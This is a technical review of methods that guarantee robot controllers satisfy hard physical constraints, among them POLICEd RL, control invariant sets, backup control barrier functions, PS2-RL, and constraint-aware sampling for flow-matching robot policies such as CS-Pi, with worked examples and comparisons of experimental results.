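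Before training, a designer can check whether any suitable policy exists. With the fitted function ℓ, the conditions at the corners are linear in the coefficients of an affine policy, so a linear program can find a solution if the allowed actions form a polytope (a shape with flat sides).

Limits on the action need separate treatment, because a final tanh layer would make the policy non-affine and clipping could add bends inside the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues therefore used a large penalty to keep actions within their limits, although the other built-in methods enforce such limits exactly. If the actions at all corners of the buffer lie in a convex set of allowed actions, so do all the actions inside the buffer. A designer could then clip the finished policy, because clipping would change its actions only outside the buffer.

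### A pendulum and an arm in simulation

The first test used a pole balanced on a moving cart. While the pole leaned between 0.1 and 0.2 rad to one side, its angular velocity had to stay at or below zero so that it would not tip further. The buffer was a box in the four state variables and had 16 corners. Sampling gave a width of about 1.03 rad/s and an ε of about 0.7, so the condition is an angular acceleration of −1.4 rad/s² or less at each corner.

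Bouvier and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with an affine buffer and compared it with an ordinary PPO policy given the same penalties. Both reached the maximum reward in five runs. The policy with the affine buffer met the condition throughout the buffer by episode 1,180, while the ordinary policy never did. This shows that the affine shape makes the condition easier to learn, but the ordinary policy could have failed the condition somewhere in the buffer without breaking the limit.

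In the second test, a simulated seven-joint KUKA arm had to reach a fixed target just below a forbidden box. The test compared a POLICEd policy trained with TD3 against TD3 alone, the cost-budget method CPO, and PPO-Barrier, which trains a network to act as a barrier function. Each trained policy ran for 500 episodes.

| Method | Reached the target | Reached it without a violation | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
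|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% | −16.2 |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% | −41.3 |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% | −96.7 |
| TD3 | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% | −45.2 |
| TD3, no violation penalty in training | 99.8% | 48.8% | 53.4% | −45.7 |
| POLICEd RL, no violation penalty in training | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% | −70.1 |

CPO mostly avoided the box by not attempting the task, as it did among the hazards in the cost-budget experiments. The affine shape alone does not protect the robot, as the last row shows. Without the penalty, training did not teach the policy to move away from the box, and most episodes included a violation.

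According to the paper's text, POLICEd RL is 40% ahead in reaching the target without a violation, but in the table it leads PPO-Barrier by about 7 percentage points. TD3 also seems to have been a weak baseline, because it violated the constraint more often when trained with a penalty than without one. POLICEd RL converged in about 150,000 simulation steps, compared with about 250,000 for PPO-Barrier.

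The theorem does not directly cover the arm task, because the forbidden region is a box and a single inequality Cs ≤ L cannot describe the space around a box. By the published dimensions, the buffer extends above the box and slightly to each side, but not below it, where the target is. The state also contains the seven joint angles and the three coordinates of the arm's tip, which depend on those angles. At most one in eight corners of a box in this ten-dimensional state space could match a real pose, so a designer cannot test them all. The 100% is therefore an experimental result, and 500 episodes without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

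### Estimating the error and counting the corners

The guarantee depends on the estimate of ε. Bouvier and colleagues fit an affine function to sampled steps by least squares, but the samples may miss the state where the error is largest. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if ε is too low. Setting ε too high makes the condition at the corners harder to meet.

Abrupt changes in motion make ε large. On the pendulum task, the cart bounces when it reaches either end of its track, at ±1, so the buffer covers only cart positions from −0.9 to 0.9. The guarantee then depends on the cart staying in that range. The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, so it does not cover the random actions that PPO draws during training.

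A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. A box covering the positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm has 16,384, few enough to test in a simulator. For the 19-joint humanoid in the safety-filter experiments, the number is about 275 billion. Balestriero and LeCun point out that a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, has only n + 1 corners. But a simplex large enough to contain the full ranges of many joints would also include many states the robot cannot reach.

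### Position limits under acceleration control

The original theorem is useful in practice only if the action directly changes the rate of the constrained quantity, so, like ATACOM's theorem, it does not directly cover a position limit under acceleration control. A few months later, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) removed this restriction by giving the buffer a sloped edge.

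Let y be the constrained quantity and y_max its limit. If y changes at the rate ẏ, the buffer contains only states with

ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y),

so the permitted speed falls to zero at the limit, as in ATACOM. Within the buffer, the policy has to brake fast enough to stay under the sloped edge, and the condition at each corner becomes

ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ.

For the pendulum, the buffer ran from 0.1 to 0.2 rad and allowed entry at up to 1 rad/s, which gives β = 10 per second. With an estimated ε of 0.53, the angular acceleration must be at most −1.06 rad/s² at corners where the pole is at rest and −11.06 rad/s² at corners where it enters at 1 rad/s. The sloped edge turns the rectangle of angles and speeds into a triangle, so the buffer has 12 corners instead of 16.

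The slope also requires a longer buffer. Even if the dynamics are exactly affine (ε = 0), the motor limits β to 3.8 per second for the joint with a top speed of 2.62 rad/s, just as it limited the slope in ATACOM. The buffer then has to begin 0.69 rad before the stop, twice the distance that full braking would take.

In the pendulum simulations, none of the POLICEd policy's trajectories that entered the buffer crossed the limit, while some of the ordinary PPO policy's trajectories did. The guarantee does not cover a pole that enters the buffer too fast.

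In a second simulation, the task was to land a space shuttle softly from 500 feet by changing its angle of attack. The shuttle leveled off before touchdown under the POLICEd policy but hit the ground at high vertical speed under the ordinary policy. The shuttle's motion does not depend linearly on the angle of attack, so ATACOM and standard CBF filters could not handle this task directly. The paper leaves safety during training as an open problem.

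### More than one region

A robot arm has many limits, but POLICE can make a network affine on only one region. Applying it to two regions together makes the same neurons active in both, so the network is also affine in the space between them, where the policy may need a more complex shape.

Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025), in *mPOLICE*, solved this by giving each region its own pattern. Shifting the biases is no longer enough. Suppose a neuron with positive weight w must be on from 0 to 1 and off from 2 to 3. Its bias b would have to satisfy both b ≥ 0 and b ≤ −3w, which is impossible. mPOLICE therefore adjusts the weights too, by solving a small optimization problem for each layer. In the main experiments this added roughly 5 to 25% to the training time, but the overhead grows quickly with the network's width and depth.

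The method makes the network exactly affine on each region, but it enforces output limits with penalties at the corners. When a network learned a sine curve with constraints on two intervals, the measured violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, and the error outside the intervals rose by 64%. Ataei and colleagues tested only classification and function fitting and left reinforcement learning to future work. The method's regions must also be separate, but the buffers for two joint limits overlap wherever both joints are near their stops. A designer would have to divide the overlapping buffers into smaller pieces, each with its own corners.

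*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) guarantees a feasible output for every setting of the weights, even when the feasible set has several separate pieces. Applying it to a robot requires a known piecewise-affine model of the robot's motion. One network outputs a candidate, a second estimates the candidate's distance to each piece of the feasible set, and a quadratic program projects the candidate onto the piece estimated to be closest. A wrong estimate can lead to a larger correction but not to an infeasible output. Because the chosen piece can change abruptly, the controller can use pieces on both sides of a gap, unlike a continuous map.

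Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on double integrators, simple systems that, like the braking joint, are controlled by acceleration. The controllers stayed safe in every test that started in a verified safe set. The controllers' objective loss was about a third that of an earlier method, which retrains an unsafe network until it passes verification. Unlike a POLICEd network, ShardNet has to solve an optimization problem whenever its raw output needs correction.

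## Feasible now and feasible later

A policy can choose a feasible action at every step and still reach a state where no action is feasible. Whether this can happen depends on how far ahead the designer looked when defining the feasible action set.

Suppose the braking joint from the first section is 0.3 rad from its end stop and moves toward it at 3 rad/s. The designer counts an acceleration a as feasible if the joint is still within its range at the end of the control step. After 0.02 seconds, the remaining distance is

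d′ = 0.3 − 0.06 − 0.0002a,

which is positive for every acceleration between −10 and 10 rad/s². The check rules nothing out, although the joint needs 3²/20 = 0.45 rad to stop and can no longer avoid the impact. The table shows what happens if it brakes as hard as possible from now on.

| Steps of full braking | Speed (rad/s) | Distance left (rad) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.188 |
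| 4 | 2.2 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 1.6 | −0.022 |

The check passes for six steps. At the seventh, no acceleration in the motor's range is feasible, and the joint hits the stop at 1.73 rad/s. To avoid this, the joint would have had to start braking 0.15 rad, or two and a half control steps, earlier.

Kiemel and Kröger raise this objection to earlier work that uses a quadratic program to correct each action separately. Checking more steps ahead helps only if the check continues until the joint has stopped. For example, a joint moving at 3 rad/s, 0.42 rad from its limit, stays within its range for ten steps under full braking. It is then still moving at 1 rad/s and needs 0.05 rad to stop, but only 0.02 rad remains.

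### Control invariant sets

The remedy is to restrict the robot to states from which it can always continue safely. A set Ω of allowed states is control invariant if every state s in Ω has an allowed action a that leads back into Ω:

f(s, a) ∈ Ω,

where f(s, a) is the next state. The designer then defines the feasible action set as all the actions that lead into Ω. Any feasible action takes the robot to another state in Ω, where at least one feasible action exists again. This property is called recursive feasibility, and it turns a guarantee for the next step into one for all later steps.

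For a joint that moves toward its stop, the largest control invariant set contains the states with v² ≤ 20d. This is why the condition in the first section had to hold at the end of each step. At 3 rad/s and 0.3 rad, the joint is within its limits but outside the set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) call this passing a "point of no return" and count the state as unsafe even though the robot has not yet broken a limit.

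For most robots, nobody has a formula for the set. In *Lecture 2* of a course on control and reinforcement learning, Gros and Zanon (2021) define safe actions in the same forward-looking way and warn that computing them is "as hard as" dynamic programming.

### Computing the set in advance

The reachability analysis described in the section on filters finds the largest control invariant set, but it works on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the braking joint needs 10,000 grid points. A quadrotor with ten state variables needs 10²⁰, and an arm with seven joints needs 10²⁸.

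Before training, Schäfer and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC) to compute which combinations of state and action are safe. MPC chooses actions by repeatedly solving a short-horizon optimization problem with a model of the system. It normally runs while the robot moves, which is often too slow for fast control loops. During training and afterward, a filter projects each raw action onto the stored set of safe combinations.

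Schäfer and colleagues tested this on a nonlinear laboratory device with one degree of freedom, and they report safe exploration and stable learning on the physical hardware. This is useful evidence because few methods with such guarantees have learned on a real machine. But one degree of freedom is the easiest case. If the set were stored as a grid with 100 values per variable, two state variables and one action would need a million entries. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables and seven actions, so its grid would need 10⁴² entries.

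Robot arms have a property that makes the set easier to describe. *VBOC* (2023) proves that if an arm can avoid all violations from some pose and joint velocity, it can also do so from the same pose at any lower speed in the same direction. The proof replays the safe motion in slow motion. Suppose the original motion needs torque u at a pose where holding the arm still against gravity needs torque g. At a fraction α of the original speed, the motion needs

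α²u + (1 − α²)g.

Slowing a motion by a constant factor along the same path requires a torque that is a weighted average of u, the torque at the original speed, and g, the torque that holds the arm still. The arm can deliver this torque if the allowed torques form a convex set and the motors can hold the arm still in every pose. Any speed below a safe one is then also safe, so for each pose and direction of motion, the boundary of the safe set is a single number, the highest safe speed. A network can learn this number from solved optimal control problems, but its errors make a safety margin necessary.

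### Ending every plan in a safe state

MPC can also provide recursive feasibility while the robot moves, without a stored set for the whole state space. A terminal constraint requires each plan to end in a small set that the designer already knows to be control invariant. For the joint, the plan can end at a standstill anywhere within its range.

Suppose each plan has ten steps and ends with the joint at a standstill. After the joint carries out the first action, the remaining nine still bring it to a stop, and a tenth action of zero acceleration keeps it there. These ten actions form a valid plan for the next decision, so the optimization problem has at least one solution. The same argument applies at every later step.

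The drawback is that the joint must always be able to stop within ten steps, or 0.2 seconds, so it can never exceed 2 rad/s, even far from any limit. A longer horizon allows a higher speed but takes more computation.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines a terminal constraint with a statistical model learned from data. The model gives a confidence interval for each predicted trajectory, and the plan has to be safe for the whole interval. The safety guarantee holds with high probability during learning. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole system. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses the same kind of planning to check a learned controller's actions. The filter avoids offline computation that grows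 exponentially with the number of state variables, but it has to solve an optimization problem at every step.

A fixed backup maneuver, as in the filters described earlier, removes the need to search for a plan. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (2021) uses the fastest braking trajectory that the joint limits allow and checks it for collisions and excessive torque. Once the arm has stopped, it stays safe as long as its surroundings do not move. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) simulates such braking from many states, labels each state by whether the arm hits itself before it stops, and trains a network on the labels.

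### A barrier function built from a backup

A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) combines a simulated backup with the gradual corrections of a CBF. The designer supplies a backup policy and a small base set in which that policy can keep the robot forever. From the current state s, the controller simulates the backup for a time T and computes

h(s) = the smaller of (1) the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and (2) the margin inside the base set at time T.

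The states with h(s) ≥ 0 form a control invariant set. If the backup reaches the base set from s without a violation, it also does so from every later state on that path. The simulation tests one state at a time, so it doesn't need an explicit description of the set.

For the joint, the backup is full braking and the base set is a standstill. The simulated joint comes to rest at distance

h = d − v²/20

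from the stop. Since the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, the rate of change of h is

ḣ = −v − va/10 = −(v/10)(a + 10).

The CBF condition ḣ ≥ −λh then becomes

a ≤ −10 + 10λh/v.

Full braking satisfies this condition whenever h is not negative, so a solution always exists inside the set. The table compares the highest acceleration that each of three methods allows at 0.3 rad: the exact one-step calculation from the first section, the ordinary CBF from the section on filters, and the backup CBF. Both barrier functions use λ = 20.

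| Speed (rad/s) | Exact | Ordinary CBF | Backup CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10 | −6 | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 3.0 | no solution | −4.7 |
| 2.4 | −7.4 | no solution | −9.0 |
| 3.0 | no solution | no solution | no solution |

The backup CBF still intervenes earlier than necessary, but it allows every speed from which the joint can stop. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compared the safe sets this method produces with those from reachability analysis and polynomial methods. With a good backup policy, the set was close to the largest possible one in many practical problems.

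For a more complex robot, the controller computes ḣ from how a small change in the current state would alter each point of the simulated path. If the robot's motion depends linearly on the action, the resulting conditions are also linear in the action, so a quadratic program can enforce them as in an ordinary CBF filter.

### PS2-RL

The quality of a backup CBF depends on the backup, and designers usually write a simple one by hand. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) introduces PS2-RL, a two-phase method that trains the backup instead and then builds the barrier function into the task policy.

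The first phase trains a backup policy to reach the base set as quickly as possible without a violation. The value of a state is βᴺ if the policy arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it never does. With β = 0.99, for example, arriving in ten steps is worth 0.90 and arriving in fifty is worth 0.61. Inside the base set, a simple linear controller takes over. Only this controller and its small set need a proof, because the simulation checks the learned policy in every state the robot visits. If the learned policy fails from some state, that state is not in the control invariant set.

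In the second phase, the backup stays fixed. The task network outputs a raw action, and a *control-invariant layer* solves a quadratic program to replace it with the closest action that satisfies the backup CBF conditions. The learning algorithm differentiates through this program.

Yun and colleagues prove that if the robot starts in the control invariant set, the policy is safe for any weights of the task network, as the definition of a built-in constraint requires. They also prove that, with the layer added, the network can still approximate any continuous policy that satisfies the conditions. However, the conditions may exclude the best safe policy.

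The tests of PS2-RL used two simulated tasks, each with a reference path designed to leave the safe region. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables and two inputs had to follow a curve that reaches 2.5 m to either side of the lane's center while staying within 1.8 m of the center. In the second, a quadrotor with ten state variables and four inputs had to follow a vertical loop that reaches a height of 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The errors below are distances from the reference path, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

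| Method | Vehicle: error | Vehicle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Ordinary CBF filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
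| PS2-RL, hand-written backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative to compare because they differ only in the backup. On the quadrotor task, the learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states and the hand-written one from 60%. Near the ceiling, those shares were 69% and 36%. Being able to recover from more states let the quadrotor fly closer to its path.

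Some of the other baselines are weaker. The CBF filter for the quadrotor could keep the drone below the ceiling only by adjusting thrust, not rotation, and CPO evidently failed to learn the loop. SAC with a high penalty was almost as safe as PS2-RL and did better than the hand-written backup on the quadrotor, but it had no guarantee. The 100% figures confirm the theorem but do not test it under real conditions, because the layer used the same equations as the simulator.

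The quadrotor's trained policy depended on its layer for safety, and no episodes were safe when Yun and colleagues removed it. When they added the layer only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking errors were 41 to 45% higher. These results support training with the layer in place. They do not show that differentiating through the layer is necessary, because the experiment had no version that treated the layer as part of the environment.

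Training the task policy on one graphics card took 4.4 hours for the vehicle and 12.8 hours for the quadrotor, and each decision took 0.34 and 0.62 milliseconds, respectively. Adding two side walls to the ceiling increased the quadratic program from 110 to 312 inequalities and the decision time to 0.82 milliseconds, and all episodes were again safe. The computation needed for the backup simulation grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables, so going from ten variables to the 14 of a seven-joint arm would multiply it by at most about 2.7. The same increase would multiply the number of points in a grid with 100 values per variable by 100 million. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on an arm or any physical robot.

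### When the set is too small

External filters need the same kind of set. A filter that checks only the next position, like a built-in rule that does the same, would let the joint at 3 rad/s continue until it could no longer stop in time. Filters with a backup avoid this, but they can restrict the robot far more than safety requires.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this caution to the filter checking whether the backup would be safe rather than whether the policy would be. The paper compares the backup CBF with two other filters. Model predictive shielding, described in the section on filters, simulates one step of the policy followed by the backup. *Gatekeeper* looks for the longest time that the robot can follow the policy before switching safely to the backup, so it accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts and sometimes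 more.

In one simulation, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through it repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could avoid the obstacle only by driving into a pocket in the wall, which was its backup maneuver. With gatekeeper, the robot waited in the pocket for the first pass and then reached its goal. With model predictive shielding and the backup CBF, it kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. The robot followed its original controller 87.5% of the time with gatekeeper, 55.3% with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with the backup CBF.

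These are averages over only five trials, and Kim and colleagues designed the scene to bring out the difference. Gatekeeper also has to predict more. It simulated following the controller for up to 10 seconds and then the backup for another 12, so it had to predict the obstacle's position up to 22 seconds ahead. A less cautious filter can therefore be more vulnerable to errors in its model.

Learned filters avoid some of this computation. *FAITH* (2026) trains one network to evaluate actions and another to correct them, which takes less computation than solving an optimization problem when a robot has many motors. Because of learning errors, the condition it enforces holds only approximately, so it does not strictly guarantee recursive feasibility.

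### Limits that conflict

Two limits can each allow some actions even when no action satisfies both. At 2.4 rad/s and 0.3 rad from the stop, the joint needs an acceleration of −7.42 rad/s² or lower to avoid hitting the stop. Suppose a jerk limit also keeps the acceleration from changing by more than 4 rad/s² per step. If the joint is coasting at zero acceleration, its next acceleration must be between −4 and 4 rad/s². These ranges do not overlap, so the joint will either hit the stop or break the jerk limit.

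The joint's position and speed were in a control invariant set for the first limit, but that set was computed on the assumption that braking could begin at full strength. The designer has to include the current acceleration in the state and compute one set for both limits together, as Kiemel and Kröger do for each joint. In general, the intersection of two control invariant sets need not be control invariant, because staying in each set may require a different action.

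With many joints and obstacles, computing one common set becomes intractable again. A single backup that satisfies every limit at once avoids this problem because its action is then always feasible. This is why Yun and colleagues redesigned the base set and retrained their quadrotor policies after adding the walls.

### How far a guarantee depends on its model

Critics of these methods object that a guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model, and the joint example supports them. Suppose a heavy tool reduces the joint's strongest braking from 10 to 8 rad/s² while the constraint still assumes 10. At 2.4 rad/s and 0.3 rad from the stop, the condition v² ≤ 20d holds, but the joint now needs 0.36 rad to come to rest. It hits the stop at 0.98 rad/s, and its actions all counted as feasible until the feasible set suddenly became empty.

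However, the designer needs only a bound on the model's error, not an exact model. The condition v² ≤ 16d is safe for any joint whose braking is never weaker than 8 rad/s². Delays and sensing errors can be bounded in the same way. During a delay τ, a coasting joint travels an extra distance vτ. If the sensors can be wrong, the condition has to hold for the highest speed and shortest distance consistent with the measurements. The table gives the highest measured speed that is still safe at a measured distance of 0.3 rad.

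| What the designer allows for | Highest safe speed (rad/s) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.45 |
| Braking as weak as 8 rad/s² | 2.19 |
| A delay of 0.02 s | 2.26 |
| Errors of 0.01 rad and 0.05 rad/s | 2.36 |
| All three | 1.95 |

Allowing for all three makes this joint about a fifth slower near the stop. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the errors, but overestimating them sacrifices some performance. The bounds are often hard to find. *VRA* (2026), for instance, deals with accelerations that respect a joint's position and speed limits in the calculation but that the motor cannot produce at its available voltage.

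Researchers have extended backup CBFs to handle uncertainty. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers uncertain dynamics, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers errors in the estimated state. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) requires a backup that keeps the robot in its base set for every value of the unknown parameters within a given range. A wider range makes such a backup harder to find. If a disturbance can cancel all of a joint's braking, the joint is unsafe at any distance while it is moving.

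Sampling adds a smaller error. Suppose the joint is 0.0004 rad from its stop, approaches at 0.1 rad/s and brakes fully. Halfway through the control step it is 0.0001 rad past the stop, and by the end of the step it is again 0.0004 rad away and moving back. The condition v² ≤ 20d catches this overshoot, which a position check at the sample times misses. The largest such error is aΔt²/8, where a is the braking deceleration and Δt is the control step. That is 0.0005 rad at fifty decisions a second and 0.0125 rad at ten.

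For more complex robots, *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (2023) checks the simulated backup at sample times, and its basic result covers only those times. PS2-RL also checks a finite number of points along each simulated path, and its guarantee covers the time between those points if the dynamics are smooth enough and the controller runs fast enough.

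The objection applies equally to penalties learned in a simulator, and with those the designer has no inequality to adjust for a known error. The model behind a hard constraint can also be much simpler than the one the task needs. A table tennis robot has to predict spin and bounce to return a ball, but to protect a joint it needs only the joint's position, its speed and the minimum braking it can rely on.

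*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) uses this difference on a real machine. A policy trained on a detailed learned model controls the loader's speed. That model is too slow to run inside an online optimization, so a predictive safety filter uses a simpler formula with a conservative margin for the formula's error. The same formula could have controlled the loader directly, but the margin would have made control less precise. Because the policy and the filter are separate, the margin matters only when the filter checks or corrects a command.

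A bound on the error still covers only what the designer anticipated. If a person steps into the arm's path or a gear slips, the robot may end up outside the control invariant set, where the method defines no feasible action, so the controller needs a rule for that case too. For the joint with the heavy tool, the rule could be to keep braking fully, which cuts the speed at impact from 2.4 to 0.98 rad/s.

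## Constraints known only at deployment

A robot's joint limits are known before training, but some constraints are known only once the robot is at work. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) gives the example of a wine glass next to a drawer that the robot has to open. Such cases are common for large pretrained policies. Vision-language-action models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. They learn largely by imitating demonstrations. Retraining one for every new object on a table is impractical, so the constraint has to be applied while the policy generates its next motion.

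### From noise to a motion

Many of these policies use flow matching, which *Dense-Jump Flow Matching with Non-Uniform Time Scheduling for Robotic Policies* (2025) sets out for robots. The policy draws random numbers a₀ from a Gaussian and changes them according to

da/dt = v(a, t, o)

from t = 0 to t = 1. Here v is a trained network, o is what the robot observes, and t measures progress from noise to finished action, not physical time. During training, the designer mixes a demonstrated action a₁ with noise ε,

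aₜ = t a₁ + (1 − t) ε,

and the network learns the average direction from the noise to the action. Diffusion policies also start from noise and remove it step by step. The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of motions. For a seven-joint arm, a chunk of 16 joint positions contains 112 numbers.

Different starting noise can produce different routes. Suppose half the demonstrations pass a post at position 0 on the left, at −1, and half on the right, at +1. The policy's samples then cluster tightly around these two values. If someone then puts down a glass that blocks positions −1.5 to −0.6, the robot should go right, because that route is safe and the policy has learned it from the demonstrations.

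The general goal is to sample from the policy's distribution after removing the unsafe actions and rescaling the probability of the rest. The truncated Gaussian from the section on projection is one such distribution, but a flow policy's density has no simple formula.

### Four ways to add the constraint

Guidance adds the gradient of a cost, such as closeness to the glass, to each step from noise to action. A half-finished sample is mostly noise, so its own cost means little. Guidance therefore usually evaluates the cost at the average of all the finished actions the sample could still become. At the start of the example, that average is 0, where the post stands, so a cost that is zero away from the glass does not push the sample to the right. Once the sample has settled on the left, the gradient only pushes it toward the edge of the glass. Real arms have the same problem. Bhattacharya and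 colleagues found two joint configurations that put the hand in the same place to within 0.02 mm, while the average of the two put it 31 cm away.

Rejection discards unsafe samples and draws again. On average, this takes two draws in the example, but a thousand if only one sample in a thousand is safe. *BayesFP* (Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos, 2026) uses a related method that reweights samples during generation, and tests it on π0.5 and other pretrained policies. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, methods of this type need more samples as the safe set shrinks.

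Projecting the finished sample moves it from −1 to −0.6, between the glass and the post. This position is safe, but almost no demonstrations went there. In *HardFlow* (2025), correcting plans only after sampling made them meet the constraints, but the robot could not reliably carry them out because they were physically inconsistent.

The fourth option, masking, is for policies that choose from a finite list of moves, as a language model chooses its next word. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple motion model to predict where each move would take an indoor navigation robot. If a move would break a rule, its score is set to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Suppose the policy gives "forward" a probability of 0.7, "left" 0.2 and "right" 0.1. If "forward" is unsafe, "left" rises to 0.67 and "right" to 0.33.

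In simulated homes, three pretrained policies obeyed the rules in 71 to 84% of episodes without masking and in every episode with it. A conventional filter that replaced unsafe moves with a default, such as turning in place, was just as safe. Masking had higher task success than the filter in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. With 200 episodes per setting, each difference could be due to chance, but the consistent direction suggests that the policy's next choice is better than a fixed default. A softer version of masking that only made unsafe moves less likely completed more tasks but obeyed the rules in 83 to 96% of episodes.

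Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, point out that SafeDec looks only one step ahead, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "reach a charger within 60 steps". Like a filter with a backup controller, their method keeps a move only if a second policy, designed to satisfy the rule, could still satisfy it afterward. Their guarantee requires an exact motion model and a known map.

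### How CS-Pi works

CS-Pi combines projection and rejection for flow policies. It uses the projected action as a starting point for another sample:

1. Draw an action chunk â from the policy.
2. Find the closest safe chunk a_c and its distance δ from â. If δ is practically zero, execute â.
3. Otherwise, compute n = k/(k + δ) and mix the safe chunk with fresh noise: aₙ = n a_c + (1 − n) ε.
4. Run the unmodified policy from t = n to t = 1 to get a new chunk, and return to step 2.
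5. If no chunk is safe after a fixed number of repetitions, project the last one and execute the result.

The constant k determines how much noise the method adds. In the example, the first draw is −1, the closest safe position is −0.6, and δ is 0.4. With k = 0.4, n is 0.5 and the mixture is −0.3 + 0.5ε. Because the two routes are symmetric, the policy turns a mixture above 0 into +1 and one below 0 into −1. The mixture is positive if ε exceeds 0.6, which happens 27% of the time. The method has about an 80% chance of finding the right-hand route within five repetitions.

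With k = 4, n is 0.91 and ε would have to exceed 6, which almost never happens. The method therefore uses the projected position, −0.6, instead. If k is close to 0, every repetition starts from almost pure noise, as in rejection.

Bhattacharya and colleagues derive the distribution of the next draw. If the policy sampled exactly, it would be the policy's own distribution multiplied by a Gaussian of width δ/k centered near the projected chunk. They do not prove that the repetitions eventually reach a safe action.

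In a two-dimensional test with one of two routes blocked, CS-Pi moved 86% of the blocked draws to the open route, while projection moved none. Rejection moved 92.5% with about the same amount of computation, since roughly half of all draws were safe. CS-Pi needs less computation than rejection only when safe draws are rarer.

### Results on a shelf and a real arm

In the main simulation, a seven-joint Franka arm had to take a small cube from a shelf and put it on a table among obstacles that were absent during training. The real arm, controlled by a version of π0.5, had to put an apple on a plate without touching nearby objects. Safe success means completing the task without a collision. The simulation had 150 tasks, and the real arm made 20 attempts per method.

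| Method | Shelf: safe success | Shelf: collisions | Shelf: time per attempt | Real arm: safe success | Real arm: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.3% | 80.0% | 4.6 s | 10% | 0.069 s |
| Guidance | 32.0% | 0.7% | 22.1 s | 25% | 0.139 s |
| Trust Sampling | 53.3% | 12.0% | 89.7 s | 20% | 0.135 s |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7% | 38.7% | not given | not tested | not tested |
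| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% | 49.0 s | 40% | 0.099 s |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 44.7% | 8.0% | 167 s | not tested | not tested |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 3.3% | 76.0 s | 55% | 0.143 s |

Trust Sampling is a more careful form of guidance, and SafeFlowMatcher applies control barrier functions during sampling. On the shelf, guidance led to the fewest collisions, but it often moved the arm away from the cube as well as the obstacles.

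CS-Pi's lead on the shelf is large, though its 81.3% success rate may be somewhat lucky, since four repeat evaluations gave between 70.7% and 78.7%. CS-Pi was also the only method with a projection as a fallback, and without it the rate was 74.0%. The fallback mattered more when the arm had to move among 16 spheres. CS-Pi succeeded in 91.8% of those attempts with the fallback and 69.9% without it, while projection alone succeeded in 62.1%.

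On the shelf, noise made up less than 1% of the mixture on average, so each new draw stayed close to the projected path. CS-Pi therefore probably succeeded mainly by making a projected path more like the policy's normal motions, and rarely by switching to a different route. Adding much more noise lowered the success rate to 66.7%.

The real-arm results are less certain. CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts and projection in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement over the policy alone, which succeeded twice, is much less likely to be due to chance.

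In logs from the real arm, the policy's first draw was safe for 74% of the chunks, and repeated draws produced a safe one for another 21%. The fallback handled the remaining 5%, but these chunks occurred in 15 of the 20 attempts. The fallback's plans still overlapped the modeled obstacles by a median of 9.7 mm, because its safety guarantee requires an exact projection and the numerical solver found only an approximate one.

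Even a plan without overlap could lead to contact, because the hand stopped about 50 mm short of each commanded position. The safe set also did not cover joint speed. In the fallback chunks, 2% of the commands exceeded the speed limit, but the arm never did because its controller only partially followed the commands.

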